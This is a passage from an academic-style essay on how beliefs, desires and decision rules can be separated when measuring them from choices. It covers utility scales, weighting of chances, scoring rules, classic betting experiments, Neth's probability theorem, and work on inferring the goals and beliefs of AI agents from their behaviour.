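These judgements must be consistent with one another. If going from A to B matters more than going from D to E, and going from B to C matters more than going from E to F, then going from A to C must matter more than going from D to F. With enough things to compare, conditions of this kind determine a utility scale except for its zero point and unit.

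Measuring desire requires comparing the steps between levels, whereas comparativists about belief can start by comparing the levels themselves. The probability that one of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, so one level of confidence can be measured against others. The values of prizes don't usually add up like this. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth much more together than separately, and a second frying pan may add almost nothing to the first.

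The economist Daniel Ellsberg asked in 1954 whether the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern measured was the same quantity as the older idea of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. He held that the two come from different operations, which needn't give the same numbers. Suppose that a saver says that, for sums up to £100, every extra pound matters to her as much as any other. But she is indifferent between £25 for sure and an even chance of £100 or nothing, and between £64 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of £100. If we let £100 be worth 100, the two methods give these values:

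| Sum | From her direct judgements | From her choices between lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £25 | 25 | 50 |
| £64 | 64 | 80 |
| £100 | 100 | 100 |

The scales rank the sums in the same order but differ on the relative sizes of the steps between them. She says that going from £25 to £100 matters three times as much to her as going from nothing to £25, but her choices between lotteries imply that the two steps matter equally.

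The philosopher Schwarz holds that every desire has a comparative strength, and that a utility function represents this strength. If the saver's direct judgements are accurate, the first scale represents the strength of her desires. In that case she doesn't follow the expected-utility rule, which would make the even chance of £100 worth £50 to her. But a rank-dependent rule with the risk function r(x) = x² fits both choices, because it gives an even chance a weight of ¼ and an 80 per cent chance a weight of 0.64. On this account she wants each pound equally and dislikes risk.

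A defender of the expected-utility rule can say that the second scale represents the person's desires and that she is mistaken about them. She might, for example, be reporting how much satisfaction the money would bring rather than how much she wants it. If we used "utility" only for whatever the lotteries measure, the disagreement would disappear, but so would the claim that people choose between lotteries because of how strongly they want the prizes. Experimenters have tried to find out whether the two scales agree for most people.

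Direct judgements aren't always free of belief either. How much the cook wants the jug depends on how likely she thinks it is to leak. To separate her desires from her beliefs completely, we would have to describe each alternative so fully that the description settled everything she cares about. She would then be comparing steps between whole ways her life could go, which is much harder than comparing a jug with a frying pan.

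It can also be unclear what someone is doing when they judge that two steps matter equally. If the saver decides by imagining what risks she would take, she is answering von Neumann and Morgenstern's question. If she imagines how much she would pay for each step, she is measuring her desires against money, and the result depends on how the value of a pound to her changes with how many she has. Economists who accept only choices as evidence may object to these judgements and to preferences under imagined chances, but realists can treat the judgements as fallible reports of a real difference in desire.

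## Separating belief from desire when the decision rule is uncertain

People may not maximise expected utility, so measuring their beliefs and desires also requires assuming or testing a decision rule. If the rule is wrong, it can distort either the belief function or the desire function.

### One price with three explanations

A ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Three people would each pay at most £36 for it, for different reasons:

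- Dina gives rain a probability of 0.36 and values every pound equally. The ticket is worth 0.36 × 100 = 36 to her.
- Carl gives rain a probability of 0.6, but £x is worth only √x to him. The ticket is worth 0.6 × √100 = 6, which is also the value of £36.
- Wanda gives rain a probability of 0.6 and values every pound equally, but she follows a rank-dependent rule and squares her chance of doing better than the worst result. The ticket is worth 0.6² × 100 = 36 to her.

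An observer who assumes that everyone maximises expected money will conclude that all three give rain a probability of 0.36, which is wrong for Carl and Wanda. Suppose the observer then learns that Wanda's probability is 0.6, but still assumes that she maximises expected utility. The observer will infer that £36 is worth 0.6 times as much to her as £100, and so wrongly conclude that she has Carl's utility function.

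Larger prizes don't help, because all three would pay £72 for a ticket that pays £200 if it rains. Other kinds of ticket do.

| Person | £100 if it rains | £100 if it's dry | £200 if it rains, £100 if it's dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | £36 | £64 | £136 |
| Carl | £36 | £16 | £156 |
| Wanda | £36 | £16 | £136 |

Dina's prices for rain and dry weather add up to £100, unlike the others'. Carl pays more than Wanda for the last ticket because he is less averse to risking a given sum when he is sure of getting at least £100.

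We can identify each person from the prices only because we allowed just three explanations. Someone with Wanda's prices might instead have a confidence of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in dry weather, with no special attitude to risk. These don't add up to 1, but some theories of belief allow that. If this person would also pay £36 for a ticket with a known 60 per cent chance of £100, the squaring probably reflects how they treat chances in general, not their opinions about the weather.

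### Correcting reported probabilities

The same distortions affect people who are paid for accurate forecasts. Suppose we use the husband's payments, which are now £100(1 − (1 − r)²) for a report of r if the event happens and £100(1 − r²) if it doesn't. People who maximise expected money do best to report their real confidence, but someone with Carl's utility function who is 0.8 confident does best to report about 0.74. Compared with reporting 0.8, this lowers the payment from £96 to £93 if the event happens, but raises it from £36 to £45 if it doesn't. Offerman and Palley (2015) note in *Lossed in translation* that earlier experiments had found this shift towards 0.5. Someone who values every pound equally but gives an 80 per cent chance a weight of 0.74 would also report 0.74.

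We can correct the report without knowing which explanation is right. If someone reports 0.74 for an event that they know has an 80 per cent chance, we can take their report of 0.74 for any other event to mean a confidence of 0.8. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended payment schemes for eliciting confidence, which usually work only for people who maximise expected money, to people who weight chances or treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In the experiment, participants gave percentages for statements they were unsure about, like the example in their instructions that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. The experiment showed that the correction is practical. It is harder to show that the corrected numbers are right, because there is no independent record of how confident each participant was.

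The correction also assumes that people treat known and unknown chances alike. Suppose someone is 0.8 confident of snow but dislikes betting on unknown chances, so they treat snow like a known chance of 0.7 and no snow like a known chance of 0.1. The corrected numbers will be 0.7 and 0.1. They add up to only 0.8, so they can't both be ordinary probabilities, but we can't tell from them whether the shortfall comes from the person's confidence or from a dislike of unknown chances. Utility might also differ between known and unknown chances. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, point out that theories which explain this dislike entirely by how people weight events depend on utility being the same for both.

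The economists Sandroni and Shmaya describe a way to avoid the distortion instead of correcting it. We offer only two sums of money, and a more accurate forecast earns a better chance of the larger one. In our example, a report of r now earns a chance of 1 − (1 − r)² of the larger sum if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it doesn't. For someone who is 0.8 confident, reporting 0.8 gives an overall chance of 84 per cent, and reporting 0.74 gives 83.6 per cent. Anyone with that confidence who prefers a better chance of the larger sum should report 0.8, whether their utility function is like Dina's or like Carl's. The method works only if people correctly combine their own confidence with the stated chances, and want the prize equally whether or not the event happens. The incentive to be careful is also weak, since reporting 0.74 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance by only 0.4 percentage points.

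One could also measure the weights instead of trying to remove them. Carvalho (2015) adapts the payments to do this in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. Knowing the weights is enough to predict someone's bets, but not to find out how likely that person thinks rain is.

### A die with nonsense syllables

The first experiments on the utility of money had to deal with both unknowns, belief and desire. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* recounts how the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee offered bets on poker dice to ten Harvard students and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. They told the participants the odds and assumed the participants believed them. On this assumption, the students mostly disliked risk and the guardsmen mostly liked it. But the guardsmen may instead have thought their chances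 were better than the stated odds. Mosteller and Nogee saw that they could also have assumed that every cent had the same value to the participants and used the same choices to calculate the participants' probabilities.

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955; published as a book in 1957), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, set out to measure both quantities without either assumption. Following Ramsey, they first looked for an event that people believe to degree one half. A coin didn't work because most people in the pilot studies preferred to bet on one side over the other. Odd and even numbers on an ordinary die failed for the same reason. They then had a die made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 students in the main experiment were willing to bet on either syllable, and would switch sides for one extra cent.

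The students had come to earn two dollars for two hours of office work and gambled with their wages instead. To measure their utilities, Davidson and colleagues gave losing 4 cents a value of −1 and winning 6 cents a value of 1. They then looked for a loss c that made an even gamble between winning 6 cents and losing c as good as losing 4 cents for sure. By the expected-utility rule,

½ × 1 + ½ × u(lose c) = −1,

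so losing c has a value of −3. Further comparisons, nearly all between two gambles, found the sums with values of −5, 3 and 5. For one student, the loss with a value of −3 was between 10 and 11 cents. It would have been 14 cents if every cent had mattered equally, so this student was cautious about small losses.

For 15 of the 19 students, the comparisons were consistent with a single utility scale, within the limits of the method. When the experimenters retested eight of them days or weeks later, the new bounds overlapped the old ones in 42 of 48 comparisons. Of the other four students, two were reluctant to gamble at all, and two were tense and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

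The experimenters then used the utilities to measure belief. They made a die that could land on only four faces and asked seven of the 15 students to bet on one of them. Suppose that a student is indifferent between these gambles, with the outcomes given by their utilities:

| Gamble | If the face comes up | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 1 |

If s is the student's degree of belief that the face will come up, 3s − (1 − s) = −3s + (1 − s), so s is ¼. In practice, the experimenters varied one of the sums until the student switched options, and repeated the test with two other pairs of options. For five students, a single value of s fitted all three tests. The midpoints of these students' ranges for s averaged 0.206, so most of them seemed slightly less confident than the true chance of 0.25 justified. Davidson and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Preston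 and Baratta, which assumed that every cent has the same value and got 0.195 for the same chance. Mosteller and Nogee's results suggested a figure no lower than 0.25.

Davidson and colleagues measured belief from choices without assuming either function in advance, but they assumed the decision rule. The syllable test can't detect someone who gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the weight goes to the better outcome whichever syllable it depends on. For such a student, the equation for c should have been 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × u(lose c) = −1. The true value of losing c would be about −2.33, but the experimenters would record it as −3, mistaking the student's dislike of risk for a stronger dislike of losing money.

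Some of their comparisons could reveal the mistake, such as one between an even gamble on outcomes worth 5 and −1 and another on outcomes worth 3 and 1. The expected-utility rule values both gambles at 2. The student with the weight of 0.4 would value them at 1.4 and 1.8 and prefer the second. But the experimenters knew the sums of money only approximately. For four of the 15 students, the bounds on the win with a value of 5 were at least 8 cents apart, so a modest weighting of chances could go unnoticed.

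The bets on the four-sided die also test the rule to some extent, because the face sometimes brought the better outcome and sometimes the worse one. With correct utilities, a student who squared chances as Wanda does would seem to give the face a probability of 1/16 in one test and 7/16 in another. None of the five students showed so large a gap, though some of their ranges were wide. In one test, a student's answers allowed any probability from 0 to 0.27. Davidson and colleagues presented the results on belief mainly to illustrate the method. Ellsberg and others doubted that the utilities would carry over to larger sums. Moscati reports that Suppes himself later called such studies "entirely too fragile" for the claims people made about utility theory.

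### Direct judgements and risky choices

The saver described earlier made choices between lotteries that seemed to contradict her judgement that every pound mattered equally. The contradiction disappeared if she squared the probabilities. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) tested whether the two kinds of evidence agree in real people by measuring the utility of money once from choices between risky options and once from direct judgements of how strongly people preferred one sum to another.

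Utilities from risky choices are often inconsistent if we assume the expected-utility rule. For example, suppose someone values every pound equally but gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.2 and an even chance a weight of 0.4. They are then indifferent between

- £20 for sure and a 10 per cent chance of £100;
- £40 for sure and an even chance of £100;
- £16 for sure and an even chance of £40.

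If £100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the expected-utility rule gives £20 a utility of 0.1 and £40 a utility of 0.5. It then gives £16 a utility of 0.25, so £16 seems to be worth more than £20. With the right weights, all three choices fit a utility function in which every pound is worth the same. *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) reports an experiment that measured utility in five ways and found clear violations of expected utility.

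Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker found that prospect theory, which lets the weight people give an outcome differ from its probability, removed the inconsistencies in their data and gave a single utility scale. They call it remarkable that this scale also agreed well with the direct judgements, since nothing in the analysis of the choices required it to. The result supports the idea that desire has a strength that affects both choices and judgements. It isn't conclusive, because people might apply the same rule of thumb about money in both tasks. It also doesn't separate desire from belief about uncertain events, unless we assume that participants believed the chances they were told.

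Experimenters can keep both belief and weighting out of a utility scale by using the same event throughout. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two gambles in each row:

| First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|
| £80 if E, £10 otherwise | £50 if E, £30 otherwise |
| £110 if E, £10 otherwise | £80 if E, £30 otherwise |

In both rows, a larger prize under E makes up for getting £10 instead of £30 otherwise. The step from £50 to £80 must therefore matter as much as the step from £80 to £110. This inference holds regardless of the person's confidence in E or the weight they give it, because E always brings the better prize and so has the same weight in all four gambles. The inference fails if the decision rule makes an event's weight also depend on the size of the prizes. Where it holds, we can use the utility scale to measure the weights of events, but we need further evidence to divide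 each weight into belief and attitude to risk.

### When the rule is left completely open

Each of these methods assumes something about the rule. The problem is extreme when computer scientists try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces exactly that behaviour. An agent that seeks the highest reward also behaves just like one that has the opposite rewards and seeks the lowest. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann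 argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, and that the reversed one is about as simple. They conclude that we need assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't provide. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already shown how a program could work with a short list of explanations. For example, someone who goes to one doughnut shop instead of another may prefer it, may not know that the other is open, or may have given in to temptation.

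Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, fix the rule and the desires and ask how much we can then learn about belief from behaviour. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility, that we can observe this utility, and that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the setting where we observe it. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and we want to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Two models of the disease can fit everything we have observed but favour different treatments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the system sees in one treatment over the other could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. If the system pursues its own measure of health, and this measure is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real one is, the guaranteed range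 widens to −0.64 to 0.82. If we don't know how the two measures are related, we can learn nothing about the choice from its behaviour. Belief can also be harder to infer than desire in experiments. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that the motivations of simulated agents could be inferred almost perfectly from how they moved around, but their "belief systems" were identified less than half the time. Agents with different belief systems could all behave neutrally in this task, which may explain part of the gap.

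### Probability without expected utility

Belief is easier to recover if we offer only choices between bets with the same prizes. Suppose Wanda can have a ticket that pays £100 if it rains or one that pays £100 if a ball drawn from ten has one of six chosen numbers. She is indifferent, because squaring two equal chances leaves them equal. Carl is indifferent too, because his utility function affects both tickets in the same way. Both therefore give rain a probability of 0.6. Dina prefers the rain ticket to one that wins on three numbers, but not to one that wins on four. With a hundred balls, she is indifferent when the other ticket wins on 36 numbers, so she gives rain a probability of 0.36.

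Neth has turned this idea into a theorem. Its conditions apply only to tickets that yield the better of two prizes if some event happens and the worse one otherwise:

- The person prefers at least one prize to another.
- Which of two events they would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes.
- For any two prizes, their preferences among the tickets are complete and transitive.
- They like the better prize for sure at least as much as any ticket for it, and any ticket at least as much as the worse prize for sure. Neth calls this *Certain Prize*.
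- If they prefer a ticket on X to a ticket on Y, they still do when both tickets also win on some event Z that excludes X and Y, and the same holds in reverse. Neth calls this *Alternative Prize*.
- If they prefer a ticket on X to a ticket on Y, we can divide the possibilities so finely that they still do when the ticket on Y also wins on any one of the pieces. Neth calls this *Event Richness*.

Neth proves that the first five conditions hold exactly when the person's preferences between tickets rank events in a way that meets de Finetti's requirements. If the sixth also holds, exactly one probability function fits this ranking. We then find the probability of rain as Savage does, by comparing rain with sets of equally likely events, such as sequences of coin tosses. Neth's contribution is to replace the sure-thing principle with Certain Prize and Alternative Prize, which are much weaker.

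The difference matters because many people violate the sure-thing principle. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| One | $1 million for sure | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Two | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Some people prefer the first option in choice one and the second option in choice two. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second preference implies the opposite. No utility function fits both preferences, so Ramsey's and Savage's theorems don't apply. Neth's theorem can still apply, because it places no conditions on gambles with three outcomes.

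It even allows clear mistakes. Neth cites a 1998 study by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which most participants chose the second of these gambles:

- a 90 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 5 per cent chance of $12;
- an 85 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and a 10 per cent chance of $12.

The first gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching $14 or $96. Neth's method can still attribute probabilities to people who choose the second gamble. The method also allows people to find most outcomes incomparable, such as a career as a doctor and one as a rock star.

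Neth thinks this makes it possible to give useful advice. If we can find someone's probabilities only when they already maximise expected utility, there is no point in advising them to do so. Neth's example is Ann, who would rather win a dollar if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Suppose she is then offered two tickets that both pay $2 on yellow. One also pays $1 on red, and the other also pays $1 on black. Her first preference shows that she thinks red more likely than black, so we can advise her to take the ticket that pays on red. This advice is not trivial, because she could meet all of Neth's conditions and still prefer the other ticket.

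The theorem needs only part of a decision rule. People must prefer to stake the better prize on the event they are more confident of, and nothing else may affect the choice. Neth accepts that someone who enjoys the thrill of gambling may violate Certain Prize. Alternative Prize fails for people who dislike unknown chances. Suppose, as in Ellsberg's example, that an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Such a person may prefer a bet on red to one on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance, to one on "red or yellow", which doesn't. Neth excludes these people, along with those whose beliefs aren't additive.

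Even when someone meets the theorem's conditions, the probabilities it yields can be wrong. The downhearted husband, who would enjoy money half as much without his wife, satisfies all of Savage's axioms and therefore Neth's weaker ones. The theorem gives his wife's survival a probability of ⅔, although he thinks her chances are even. Nora, whose belief in rolling an even number was only ¼, would bet on it just as she would on five balls out of ten, so the theorem gives it a probability of ½. This is no problem for someone who, like Neth, takes only comparisons of confidence to be psychologically real, but a realist about Nora's ¼ would say that ½ is wrong.

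Neth's method needs hardly any information about desire. Someone who distinguishes only a good outcome from a bad one can have exact probabilities if they compare enough events. For the same reason, the method can't measure how much people want things. Even if we know that Carl and Wanda both give rain a probability of 0.6, their price of £36 doesn't show which of them cares less about each extra pound. To find that out, we need the ticket that pays £200 or £100, or some other evidence about the rule they follow.
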